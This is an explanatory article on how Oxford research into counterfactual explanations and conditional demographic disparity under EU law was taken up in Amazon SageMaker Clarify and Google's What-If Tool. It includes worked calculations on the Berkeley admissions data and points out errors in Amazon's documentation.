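# Oxford Internet Institute research in Amazon SageMaker Clarify and Google's What-If Tool

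## The Oxford research and the two tools

The Governance of Emerging Technologies programme at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, studies the law, ethics and technology of artificial intelligence. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, leads the programme and coordinates it with Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist, and Chris Russell, a specialist in machine learning. Amazon and Google each credit one of their joint papers in widely distributed software. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a service that checks machine-learning models on Amazon's cloud, computes a measure of bias proposed in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020). Google's What-If Tool, a free program for exploring how a model behaves, can take one case and find a similar one that the model decided differently. Google's documentation for the tool cites *Counterfactual Explanations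 Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017).

A company that cites a paper may not have built what the paper describes, and if it has, people may not use it.

### A lawyer, an ethicist and a computer scientist

In Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS*, Mittelstadt described the question behind the collaboration as how to explain an automated decision in a way that is ethically desirable, legally compliant and technically feasible. One discipline probably couldn't answer that alone, because a lawyer may not know whether a machine can compute what a court would accept, and a programmer may compute statistics that no court has asked for. When the group turned from explanation to fairness, Mittelstadt said, they found a fairly large gap between most of the technical work and the way courts apply the law.

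The Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies* ran from January 2019 to December 2024, according to its page, so some of the work that people associate with it, including the 2017 paper, predates it. The institute announced the programme publicly in December 2019 in *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies*, where Mittelstadt spoke of bringing together work already under way. The funders included the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), the British Academy and the Miami Foundation. At the time of the 2017 paper, Wachter had been at the Oxford institute for less than a year, and Russell held posts at the University of Surrey and the Turing.

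Wachter studied at the law faculty in Vienna and at Oxford, according to a biography from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). She is now a professor at Oxford and a Humboldt Professor at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile, *Prof. Sandra Wachter*. Russell later went to Amazon as a senior applied scientist. Oxford still listed him at Oxford and the Turing in April 2021, four months after Clarify came out, so he probably moved after the launch.

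### Explaining a closed model

Both papers deal mainly with classifiers, models that sort people into categories. A lender building one, for example, would start with old loan applications whose outcomes it knows. Each application is a row of data (income, savings, employment) plus a label, the recorded outcome, say 1 for a good borrower and 0 for a bad one. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier then takes a new application and produces a prediction, an estimate of the label, often as a score that the lender turns into yes or no by choosing a cut-off. Either the labels or the predictions can disadvantage a group without the other doing so.

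A person could read the rule in a very small model, but large models are much harder to understand. Wachter and colleagues point to networks with more than ten million internal parameters, whereas human working memory can hold about seven items. Companies may also withhold a model's details to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, or because they fear applicants will game the system. Such a model is called a "black box" because outsiders can observe only its inputs and outputs.

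The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, turned this into a legal problem. *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, an account of Wachter's influence that the University of Oxford submitted to the UK's national research assessment, describes a persistent rumour in 2016 that the law would ban every machine-learning system that could not fully explain its logic. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 article that the GDPR contains no such right to explanation.

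They based their case on the text. The word "explanation" occurs only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not legally binding. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 22, the main provision on such decisions, covers only fully automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute is over what "meaningful information" means. On the narrow reading, a company must describe in general terms how its system works, while on the broad reading it must also tell an individual why the system decided as it did in her case. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé disagreed with the narrow reading, arguing in an article that a "right to legibility" exists, and other lawyers joined in. The narrow reading had some official support at the time, since guidelines from the EU's data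 protection authorities described the duty as providing information about consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision".

In the counterfactual paper, Wachter and colleagues tried to avoid this dispute. They argued that an explanation should help the person who receives it understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time. None of these requires looking inside the model. They proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe how a person's data would have had to differ for the model to reach a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it if she earned £45,000. They wanted companies to give such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the GDPR required it. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works, and the applicant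 gets something she can check or act on, though she learns little about how the model weighs everything else.

The EU's highest court did not answer the legal question until 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The case depended on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the right to ask for that "meaningful information", as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) explains. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and handing over an algorithm is not enough.

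The ruling goes against the narrow reading of 2017 but is more favorable to the method. The judges added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is very nearly a counterfactual explanation. But the press release doesn't attribute the idea to anyone, so the resemblance alone is not evidence that the Oxford paper influenced the Court.

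### Testing for discrimination under EU law

The second problem was how to tell whether a model discriminates in a sense that a European court would recognise. EU law protects groups of people who share a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or religion, but the extent of the protection varies by group. The rules on race cover employment, welfare, education, and goods and services, while those on age, disability and sexual orientation apply only at work. Many member states go further in their national law.

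*Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), the Council of the European Union's law on racial equality, gives typical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Rules can also disadvantage one sex indirectly. If an employer hires only people taller than 1.80 metres, the rule excludes far more women than men, even though it doesn't mention sex. Whether the rule is unlawful depends on whether the employer can justify it.

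A claimant first needs prima facie evidence, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination. According to Wachter and colleagues, she must show that a particular harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the treatment of others in a similar situation. If she succeeds, the burden of proof shifts to the employer or lender, who must justify the rule or otherwise refute the claim. National rules may allow her to use statistics as evidence.

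Algorithms make that first step harder. The height rule is easy to challenge because everyone can see it, but an applicant rejected by a model usually does not know the rule, who else it affected, or that a model was involved. Shoppers can compare prices in a supermarket, but they cannot easily find out which offers or advertisements a website never showed them. Wachter and colleagues argue that European discrimination law has relied heavily on people sensing that something is unfair, and that this signal fades when software makes the decision, so statistics would have to take its place.

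Computer scientists have proposed many definitions of fairness, and EU law sets no fixed threshold for any of them. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how much disparity is too much. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* calls this "contextual equality" and regards it as a deliberate strength of the law, which is why it argues that automating fairness is undesirable as well as impossible. The paper proposes conditional demographic disparity (CDD) as a standard first piece of evidence, with the verdict left to a court. CDD measures whether a group makes up more of the rejected than of the accepted once people have been split into comparable subgroups. A software company can therefore adopt CDD without contradicting the paper, as long as nobody treats the number as a ruling.

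### Amazon SageMaker Clarify

SageMaker is Amazon's cloud service for building, training and running machine-learning models. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of Clarify, a feature within it. A customer supplies a dataset and a configuration file that names the outcome to examine, the group to check and the measures to compute. Clarify then computes the measures on a cluster of machines and produces a report. Some measures need only the labels, so a customer can compute them before training a model. Others compare the model's predictions across groups. CDD comes in both forms and is one of 19 measures in the paper's sample report.

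That report shows why both kinds of measure are useful. It uses 1,000 German credit applications and compares foreign workers with everyone else. In the labels, the two groups had good credit at almost the same rate. After training, the model gave foreign workers favourable predictions at only 73% of the rate for the others. A check of the labels alone would not have revealed this gap. The 73% figure is less reliable than it looks, however, because the class-imbalance score implies that only about 3% of the applicants were not foreign workers.

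Besides measuring bias, Clarify explains predictions using SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the input features according to how much each contributed. SHAP can show a lender that income weighed heavily in a refusal, but it doesn't show what income would have been enough, as a counterfactual explanation could. Clarify can also monitor a model after launch, as often as hourly, and send an alert when a bias measure leaves the range the customer has set or when the ranking of important features shifts.

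ITPro reported in *What is Amazon's anti-AI bias tool SageMaker Clarify?* that, at launch, customers could use the feature at no additional cost wherever SageMaker was available. They do pay for machine time. Hardt and colleagues estimated that, for a million records, the label-based measures cost three cents and the prediction-based ones 13 cents. SHAP requires much more computation, costing $6.43 and taking more than 13 hours for 100,000 records on a single machine.

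Clarify's customers came from finance, healthcare, government, staffing and many other fields. Hardt and colleagues describe two customers at length. Zopa, a British lender, used Clarify to show its underwriters why a model suspected fraud, and the German football league used it to examine a model that estimates the chance of a shot going in. Both used SHAP, and neither account mentions a bias measure.

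### The What-If Tool

Google's What-If Tool is a free, open-source visual interface. It first appeared in TensorBoard, the web dashboard for Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow, and later also ran in Jupyter and Colaboratory notebooks, which combine code with its results. The user points it at a trained model and a dataset. It treats the model as a black box, so it works with many kinds of model, and in a notebook, the model doesn't have to be a TensorFlow one.

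The launch announcement, *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018), presented the tool as a way to examine a model without writing code. The tool shows each record as a dot or a picture. A user can change a value in one record, such as a person's age, and run the model again to see whether the prediction changes. A button brings up the most similar record that the model classifies differently, and this is what connects the tool to the Oxford work. Other views plot how predictions change as one feature varies, summarise the dataset, compare two models, or adjust the cut-off score for different groups to satisfy a chosen definition of fairness. One team at Google used the tool to discover that a bug had caused their model to ignore an entire feature.

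The tool keeps the data in memory on the user's own machine, which protects sensitive records but limits the size of the dataset it can handle.

Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) write in *The What-If Tool* that they first had journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind as users. After testing, they narrowed the audience to people with some machine-learning experience, such as data scientists, product managers and computer science students, because users must already have a trained model and a dataset. Clarify's customers are similar. The Oxford papers were also written with refused applicants, claimants and judges in mind. These people are unlikely to use either tool themselves, so anything they learn from one has to come through the organisation that runs the model, or through a regulator or expert with access to it.

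### Order of events

- November 2017: Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell released the counterfactual paper. The *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published it the following year.
- September 2018: Google launched the What-If Tool, with the counterfactual button already in place.
- 2020: The three released the fairness paper, which lists the What-If Tool among existing toolkits for examining models and data for bias.
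- December 2020: Amazon launched Clarify at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference. On 19 December Oxford posted a one-sentence notice, the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software* (2020).
- April 2021: The Oxford Internet Institute's full press release (2021) followed under the same title. It announced that Amazon had implemented CDD and added that Google had embedded the counterfactual method in the What-If Tool.

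## How SageMaker Clarify computes conditional demographic disparity

European judges assess discrimination case by case, and Wachter and colleagues argue that only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to do so. The Court of Justice has not been consistent about numbers. In *Seymour-Smith*, a 1999 case about compensation for dismissal, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify, and the Court did not think the women's percentage looked considerably smaller. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) cites the case and observes that the Court often does not state its thresholds.

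Wachter and colleagues want statistics to serve only as an "early warning system" that produces the same kind of figures every time, so that claimants, companies and judges argue over the same numbers. They model it on what they call the Court's "gold standard", which is to look at both the people a rule favoured and the people it hurt. Companies already cite figures about the people favoured in their defence. In the 1986 *Bilka* case, a German department store that had kept part-time workers out of its pension scheme replied that women received 81.3% of the pensions but made up only 72% of the staff.

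### Why a majority test fails minorities

Wachter and colleagues find two tests in the cases where European courts have used statistics. D is the protected group's share of the people a rule disadvantages, and A is the group's share of the people the rule favours.

- Demographic disparity exists when D > A.
- Negative dominance exists when D > 50% > A, so the protected group has to be a majority of the disadvantaged.

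The authors coined the term "negative dominance" for reasoning they found implicit in the judgments. Many of the early cases were about sex, and because women are about half the population, the two tests gave the same result.

Demographic disparity and negative dominance can give different results for a minority group. The paper gives the example of a company with 100 white and 10 black employees that makes a decision harming all 10 black employees. Under demographic disparity, the company would have to explain the decision unless it also harmed all 100 white employees. Under negative dominance, it could avoid this by harming only 10 white employees, because black employees would then no longer be a majority of those harmed. The smaller the minority, the less negative dominance protects it. A company could also divide women into subgroups, such as white, black and Asian women, until none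 was large enough to form a majority of those harmed. These problems seem decisive against negative dominance as a general standard.

### Conditioning and the Berkeley admissions

Demographic disparity also counts differences that have an acceptable explanation, so CDD compares groups only among people who share a relevant attribute. For example, if a graduate school admits 70% of white applicants with a perfect grade average, it should admit 70% of black applicants with the same average.

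The Oxford researchers credit conditional demographic disparity to the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders, who proposed it in 2013 under the name "conditional (non-)discrimination". They also note that statisticians had used the idea for more than 45 years. The Oxford researchers gave the measure its present name, argued that it suits EU law, and chose to report it as a magnitude instead of a test that a system passes or fails.

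In the form that Amazon uses, the calculation is:

DD = D − A

CDD = (n₁ × DD₁ + n₂ × DD₂ + …) ÷ n

Here n₁ is the number of people in the first subgroup, DD₁ is the demographic disparity within it, and n is the total number of people.

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the measure with a famous dataset on graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university had accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, and a dean feared a lawsuit. The public figures cover six departments, whose names the university withheld.

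| Department | Applicants | Women among the rejected | Women among the admitted | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 19 of 332 (5.7%) | 89 of 601 (14.8%) | −0.091 |
| B | 545 | 8 of 215 (3.7%) | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | −0.014 |
| C | 918 | 391 of 596 (65.6%) | 202 of 322 (62.7%) | +0.029 |
| D | 792 | 244 of 523 (46.7%) | 131 of 269 (48.7%) | −0.020 |
| E | 584 | 299 of 437 (68.4%) | 94 of 147 (63.9%) | +0.045 |
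| F | 714 | 317 of 668 (47.5%) | 24 of 46 (52.2%) | −0.047 |
| All six | 4,486 | 1,278 of 2,771 (46%) | 557 of 1,715 (32%) | +0.14 |

Across the six departments, women make up 46% of the rejected and 32% of the admitted, so DD is 0.14. Negative dominance would not detect this disparity, because 46% is not a majority. To compute CDD, Clarify multiplies each department's DD by its number of applicants and adds the results: −84.8 − 7.8 + 26.4 − 16.2 + 26.1 − 33.7 = −90.0. Dividing by the total of 4,486 applicants gives −0.020, a slight advantage for women.

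The sign flips because women mostly applied to departments with higher rejection rates. Department F rejected 94% of its applicants, while department A rejected 36% and had 825 male applicants but only 108 women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Almost all of the −0.020 comes from department A. Without it, the figure is within 0.002 of zero. Wachter and colleagues attribute the differences between departments to chance, but department A had 933 applicants and admitted 82% of the women and 62% of the men, a gap that is hard to explain by chance. Hardt and colleagues write that women had the higher admission rate in every department, which is wrong for C and E.

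The statisticians who first analysed Berkeley's admissions data tested whether the pattern was statistically significant. Wachter and colleagues prefer to report the size of the gap and let a judge decide whether it matters, because in a system that handles millions of people, even a trivial difference will pass a significance test.

### A Clarify job from start to finish

To get a CDD figure, the customer specifies the outcome, which outcome counts as favourable, the protected group (Amazon's "facet") and the conditioning attribute (Amazon's "group variable"). Clarify compares the facet with everyone else in the data. If the outcome is a number such as a price or a score, the customer picks a cut-off to turn it into yes or no. The group variable is a single column, and the open-source code, Amazon's *src/smclarify/bias/metrics/common.py*, stops with an error if the customer leaves it out.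 The customer therefore has to decide which differences between people count as an explanation for a disparity before Clarify will compute CDD.

Clarify first computes CDD on the recorded labels. After a model is trained, Clarify runs a separate copy to avoid disturbing the one serving real users, collects the copy's predictions and computes CDD again on those. CDD ranges from −1 to +1 and is positive when the protected group does worse. Clarify's "counterfactual fliptest" measure, which checks whether similar people in the two groups get different predictions, is unrelated to the Oxford method of counterfactual explanation.

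When Clarify monitors CDD after launch, it also estimates a 95% confidence interval by resampling the new data. It raises an alert only if that interval does not overlap the customer's range. Hardt and colleagues chose this design to avoid false alarms when little data has come in. But small samples produce wide intervals, so a real disparity against a small group may take a long time to trigger an alert.

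In Hardt and colleagues' German credit example, the sample configuration conditions on a housing code that marks renters, but they do not explain why renting would justify a difference. CDD was −0.0086 on the labels and 0.045 on the predictions, so foreign workers did marginally better than others in the historical data and slightly worse under the model.

The same report gives a 73% ratio between the two groups' approval rates and a gap of 0.27. Both can be true only if the model approved practically everyone who was not a foreign worker. Foreign workers were then 100% of rejected applicants, but they were also about 96% of approved applicants because they made up about 97% of all applicants. DD without conditioning, which is their share of rejections minus their share of approvals, is therefore only about 0.04, even though the model rejected more than a quarter of foreign workers and almost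 nobody else.

The same problem arises with very small groups. Wachter and colleagues discuss an employer who refuses to hire men with beards and so excludes practising Sikhs. They assume that Sikhs are 0.8% of men and that 37% of men have facial hair. Sikhs would then be about 2% of the men the rule excludes and none of those it accepts, so the DD would be about 0.02. Wachter and colleagues call a CDD of that size at Berkeley a small bias, yet this rule excludes every Sikh. They recommended the measure because it conveys magnitude, but it does so badly for very small or very large groups. A customer should read it alongside the plain approval rates, which Clarify's other measures compare.

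### An error in Amazon's documentation

The manual page *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses the Berkeley numbers and correctly calculates DD as 0.46 − 0.32 = 0.14. Its formula for the subgroups is different. It subtracts a subgroup's share of all acceptances from its share of all rejections, and does not include the protected group. Applied to the Berkeley data, this would measure how strict each department was, giving −0.231 for A and +0.214 for F. The weighted average would be −0.007 whether the protected group was women or men. The same formula appears in AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)*, where Amazon also announced that it would close Clarify to new customers in June 2026.

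The mistake seems to be confined to the manual, since Amazon's published code implements the measure from the Oxford paper. Hardt and colleagues include the protected group in their definition of DD and compute DD within each subgroup. The code does the same. In each subgroup, it divides the number of rejected people who belong to the protected group by the total number rejected, then repeats the calculation for accepted people. This procedure gives −0.020 for the Berkeley table.

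The two manual pages also explain negative values differently. One correctly states that a negative value means the disparity is against the other group, while the other page states that it means there is no disparity. A customer who relied on the incorrect explanation could take −0.30 to mean no disparity.

Developers who use AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, face a similar confusion. Its "conditional demographic disparity" function takes no conditioning attribute. It has the same form as Amazon's mistaken formula, with the protected groups as the subgroups. On the Berkeley data it would return −0.025, which happens to be close to the right answer even though the function doesn't use the departments.

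If a subgroup contains no accepted people, the protected group's share of them is zero divided by zero, which Amazon's code sets to zero. Suppose a department rejects all 100 of its applicants, 60 of them women. The code gives it a DD of +0.60, even though the department treated both sexes alike. If it had accepted all 100, its DD would be −0.60. This hardly matters with six large departments, but a conditioning attribute with hundreds of values would create many such subgroups.

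Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* that parity within subgroups is much harder to achieve when the conditioning attribute has many levels or the model produces continuous scores. They propose versions of CDD that compare the whole distribution of scores, whereas Clarify uses only which side of a cut-off each person falls on.

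### The choices Clarify leaves to its customers

AWS recommends CDD for "exploring" direct and indirect discrimination and objective justification in EU and UK law, and refers readers to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. In *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, AWS also tells customers that no model can satisfy all the measures at once and that the choice of measure depends on the case.

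The customer chooses the conditioning attribute and the alert range, but Wachter and colleagues wanted courts to decide which attributes are reasonable and how much disparity is too much. They warned against developers and companies setting such thresholds alone.

Clarify's use of an alert range is compatible with "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" if the range serves as a prompt to investigate. The paper urges companies to audit their own systems before anyone complains, and it concedes that, unless regulators intervene, only the companies will have the data and expertise to produce the statistics. Companies also cannot consult a judge before every training run. The paper's concern applies when a company treats everything inside the range as lawful.

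The conditioning attribute is the more serious problem. In *Bilka*, the disparity between men and women disappears if full-time staff are compared only with full-time staff and part-time staff only with part-time staff. But the claimant was challenging the distinction between full-time and part-time work, and the Court held that this distinction could be indirect discrimination unless the employer justified it. Conditioning on working hours therefore assumes the justification that the employer is supposed to prove. (Clarify's zeros would distort the result in this extreme case, but an attribute that closely tracked working hours could bring CDD near zero.) Weerts and colleagues give an example that is easy to imagine in a pay model: an employer who bases new salaries on old ones carries forward the existing gap between men and women. Conditioning on past salary makes much of that gap look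 explained.

It is unclear how strict courts will be about this. *Fair Enough?* (2023) lists objective justification among the open points in the law. It also discusses surveys in which people mostly judged a variable fair to use if it was relevant, and tended to treat a variable as relevant if it made predictions more accurate. If judges took that view, a company could defend almost any attribute that improved its model's predictions. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) takes the stricter view that mathematics cannot justify the choice of conditioning variables, and cites earlier work warning that these variables can encode historical unfairness. This seems right, and it applies to Berkeley too. Conditioning on department shows that the departments did not, on the whole, favour men, but it does not explain why women applied to the departments with the fewest places.

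Averaging can also hide discrimination. If two departments of equal size have disparities of +0.30 and −0.30, CDD is zero, even though one disadvantages women and the other men. Wachter and colleagues print the figures for every department, and their summary gives women's weighted shares of the rejected (40%) and the admitted (42%) separately. Amazon's function returns only the final average. Some recent studies analyze subgroups separately. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, computes a ratio between groups within each subgroup, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses conditional parity to check how recruiters and algorithms treat men and women within specific sets of candidates.

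Wachter and colleagues accept much of this in advance, writing that the usefulness of CDD "should not be overstated". Later legal work supports this caution. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a court may find a system discriminatory even if it looks fair on a given metric, and a real disadvantage may be lawful if the company can justify it. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) still describes EU law as having no explicit quantitative limits.

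### An experiment with CDD

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested how trying to make a model fairer by another standard affects CDD. They trained classifiers on three American datasets to predict whether an offender would be rearrested (COMPAS), whether a person had a high income (Adult), and whether a law school would admit an applicant (Law). During training, they applied a constraint that pushed each classifier towards demographic parity, meaning equal rates of favourable predictions for both groups. They then computed CDD, conditioning on prior convictions for COMPAS, education for Adult and grades for Law. They expressed demographic parity and CDD as ratios, where 1 means perfect equality. The table gives the results without this constraint and with it at the strength they selected.

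| Dataset and protected attribute | Demographic parity | CDD as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.58 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| Adult, sex | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.62 |
| Adult, race | 0.39 → 0.73 | 0.07 → 0.49 |
| Law, sex | 0.96 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| Law, race | 0.51 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.71 |

On Adult, both measures improved a lot, but accuracy fell from 80% to between 60% and 70%, below the 76% that always guessing "low income" would have achieved. On COMPAS, overall parity improved but CDD became much worse, because the classifier treated people with similar criminal records less equally to bring the overall rates closer together. A company that tuned its model to one fairness measure in Clarify could cause the same problem without noticing, unless it also checked CDD.

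The study doesn't establish which result a court would prefer. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues had no legal or domain experts to consult, and they say they chose both the conditioning attributes and the strength of the constraint arbitrarily. Because they always divided the smaller share by the larger, a fall in their CDD doesn't show which group was disadvantaged. They interpret the COMPAS result partly as possible reverse discrimination, which the ratio alone can't confirm. Amazon's version would have settled the question because its sign shows which group is disadvantaged.

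They would also like legislation to set a margin for such measures. A developer who stayed within it would be presumed compliant, and one who did not would have to prove there was no discrimination. Companies would then know what range to enter in a tool like Clarify. But the law would also be using a fixed number to settle much of what Wachter and colleagues wanted judges to decide.

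## How the What-If Tool finds counterfactuals

Amazon's code computes the formula that the Oxford researchers recommended. Google's What-If Tool matches their work less closely. It addresses the same question as *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* but uses a different search method, so the same applicant can get quite different explanations from the two methods.

### The Oxford method

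Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as one in which only the named variables change and everything else stays constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

To find that change, they turn training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the numbers inside the model. Their search holds the model fixed and adjusts the person's record until the model gives the desired output. The quantity to minimise is:

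λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real record, x′ is an artificial one, f(x′) is the model's output for the artificial record, and y′ is the target output. The first part is large when the output is far from the target, and the second is large when the artificial record is far from the real one. The search finds the best x′, raises the weight λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. This search can settle on a poor solution, so the researchers run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

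The distance d adds up the differences between the two records, feature by feature:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| ÷ MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| ÷ MAD₂ + …

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values and the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale, and a few extreme values hardly affect the MAD. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. The formula needs a fallback when more than half the people share a value, because the MAD is then zero. This happens with any yes-or-no feature unless the split is exactly even.

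Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. For a white student with an LSAT score of 39, the answer was a score of 34. For a black student with a score of 28, it was a score of 33.5 and being white. The search changed the race of both black students and of none of the white ones, which is evidence that being black lowered a student's predicted grades. Consistent with this, one white student got a higher prediction than the black student who scored 28, despite having worse earlier grades and a much worse LSAT score. The researchers warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

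### Google's method

The What-If Tool selects counterfactuals from the loaded records instead of creating artificial ones. *Find a Counterfactual*, by PAIR, the Google initiative behind the tool, explains that the user clicks on a record and switches on the counterfactual option. The tool then highlights the most similar record that the model classifies differently and lists the two side by side, with the differing values in green.

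Wexler and colleagues describe how the tool measures similarity:

- For a numeric feature, it divides the difference between the two records by the feature's standard deviation across the dataset.
- For a categorical feature, such as occupation, the distance is zero if the values match. If they differ, the distance is the probability that two records in the dataset share a value.

Under the categorical rule, a mismatch adds 0.82 to the distance if 90% of people share one value and 10% another, but only 0.1 if people are spread evenly over ten occupations. As a side effect, the tool readily matches people with different jobs. In the launch announcement, Wexler and colleagues showed a person whose predicted income was above $50,000 and the nearest counterfactual, who differed slightly in age and had another occupation.

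The user chooses how to combine the distances. The L1 option adds them up and is the default, because Google's researchers thought non-experts would find it more intuitive. The L2 option, which early users had asked for, squares the distances, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum, which gives more weight to a single large difference.

According to Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the counterfactual for a model with more than two classes can come from any other class. A regression model predicts a number instead of a class, so the tool looks for a record whose prediction differs by at least a set threshold. The default threshold is one standard deviation of the predictions, and users can change it with a slider. The tool ignores features that are unique to each record, such as images and long texts, unless the user supplies a custom distance function, which is possible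 only in a notebook.

The user can also edit a record by hand and run the model again. A partial dependence plot automates this for one feature. By default, it tries ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. Editing is closer to the Oxford method in one respect, because it tests a hypothetical record, but the user has to guess which change to try.

### An invented loan refusal

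Suppose a lender's model gives one point for every £1,000 of income and two for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. The lender also records whether people rent or own their homes, but the model doesn't use this. An applicant earns £30,000, has been in her job for two years and rents. She has 34 points, so the model rejects her.

For the Oxford method, suppose the MAD is £6,000 for income and two years for time in the job. She could gain the missing six points with £6,000 more income, a distance of 1, or with three more years in the job, a distance of 1.5. Any mixture of the two has a distance between 1 and 1.5. The search therefore returns the closest option, an artificial record with an income of £36,000, and the lender can tell her that she would have got the loan with that income.

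For Google's method, let the standard deviations be £10,000 and four years. Half of the people in the data rent and half own, so a mismatch costs 0.5. The lender has loaded three approved customers:

| Record | Income | Years in job | Home | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | £30,000 | 2 | Rents | – | – |
| Customer A | £31,000 | 6 | Rents | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Customer B | £35,000 | 4 | Owns | 1.5 | 0.87 |
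| Customer C | £42,000 | 2 | Rents | 1.2 | 1.20 |

The tool returns customer A under L1 and customer B under L2. Customer A earns slightly more than the applicant and has four more years in the job, although three more years alone would have been enough. Customer B owns a home, which the lender's staff might mistake for a reason for the different decision. Customer C would be the easiest comparison because C differs only in income, but neither option selects C, and C's income is £6,000 higher than the applicant needs. To find the £36,000 figure in the What-If Tool, someone would have to edit the applicant's income by hand until the decision changed.

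### Capital gains in the census data

Wexler and colleagues give an example in which editing a person's data and finding the nearest counterfactual seem to conflict. They loaded US census data on 500 people and a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. One person had capital gains of $3,411 and a score of 0.336, so the network predicted a lower income. When they changed the capital gains to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991. Yet the nearest counterfactual, a real person for whom the network predicted a high income, had no capital gains, was slightly younger and worked longer hours.

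Both results are correct. About 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, and the partial dependence plot showed that the network predicted lower income for small gains than for either none or a lot. A developer would have missed this by only raising the value, and could not have told from the neighbour alone whether the capital gains, the age or the hours explained the different prediction.

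For capital gains, the Oxford distance also needs its fallback, because 90% of the values are zero and the MAD is therefore zero. The standard deviation, which Google uses, is above zero.

### What Google credits to Oxford

In their 2019 paper, Wexler and colleagues write that Wachter calls such data points "counterfactual examples", and they cite the Oxford paper. They add that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, uses "counterfactual" differently. The FAQ explains the tool's calculation and lists the Oxford paper under "Further reading". The 2018 launch announcement presents "counterfactuals" as Google's own name for these points and doesn't mention Oxford.

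None of these documents describes the tool as running the Oxford algorithm, and Wexler and colleagues call their automatic identification of counterfactuals "novel". Google took over the term "counterfactual" and the general idea of explaining a decision through a small difference that goes with the opposite result, but not the search or the MAD. It applies the term to real data points rather than the synthetic ones the Oxford paper computes. The idea also had other sources. Wexler and colleagues name ModelTracker, an earlier tool that highlights similar records with different classifications, as one of the systems closest to theirs.

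Google had practical reasons to use a different search. The Oxford researchers used a standard training algorithm, which needs to calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They say this is efficient because modern neural networks allow that calculation. The person who gets the explanation doesn't need to see inside the model (the "black box" in the paper's title), but the company running the search needs more access. The What-If Tool doesn't need the calculation, so it also works with models that don't allow it. It also returns real records, which are always possible, whereas early versions of the Oxford search in the law-school experiment returned a race of −1.0 when only 0 and 1 had a meaning. However, Google's method can only choose from the records the user has loaded, and the nearest of 500 people may not be very similar.

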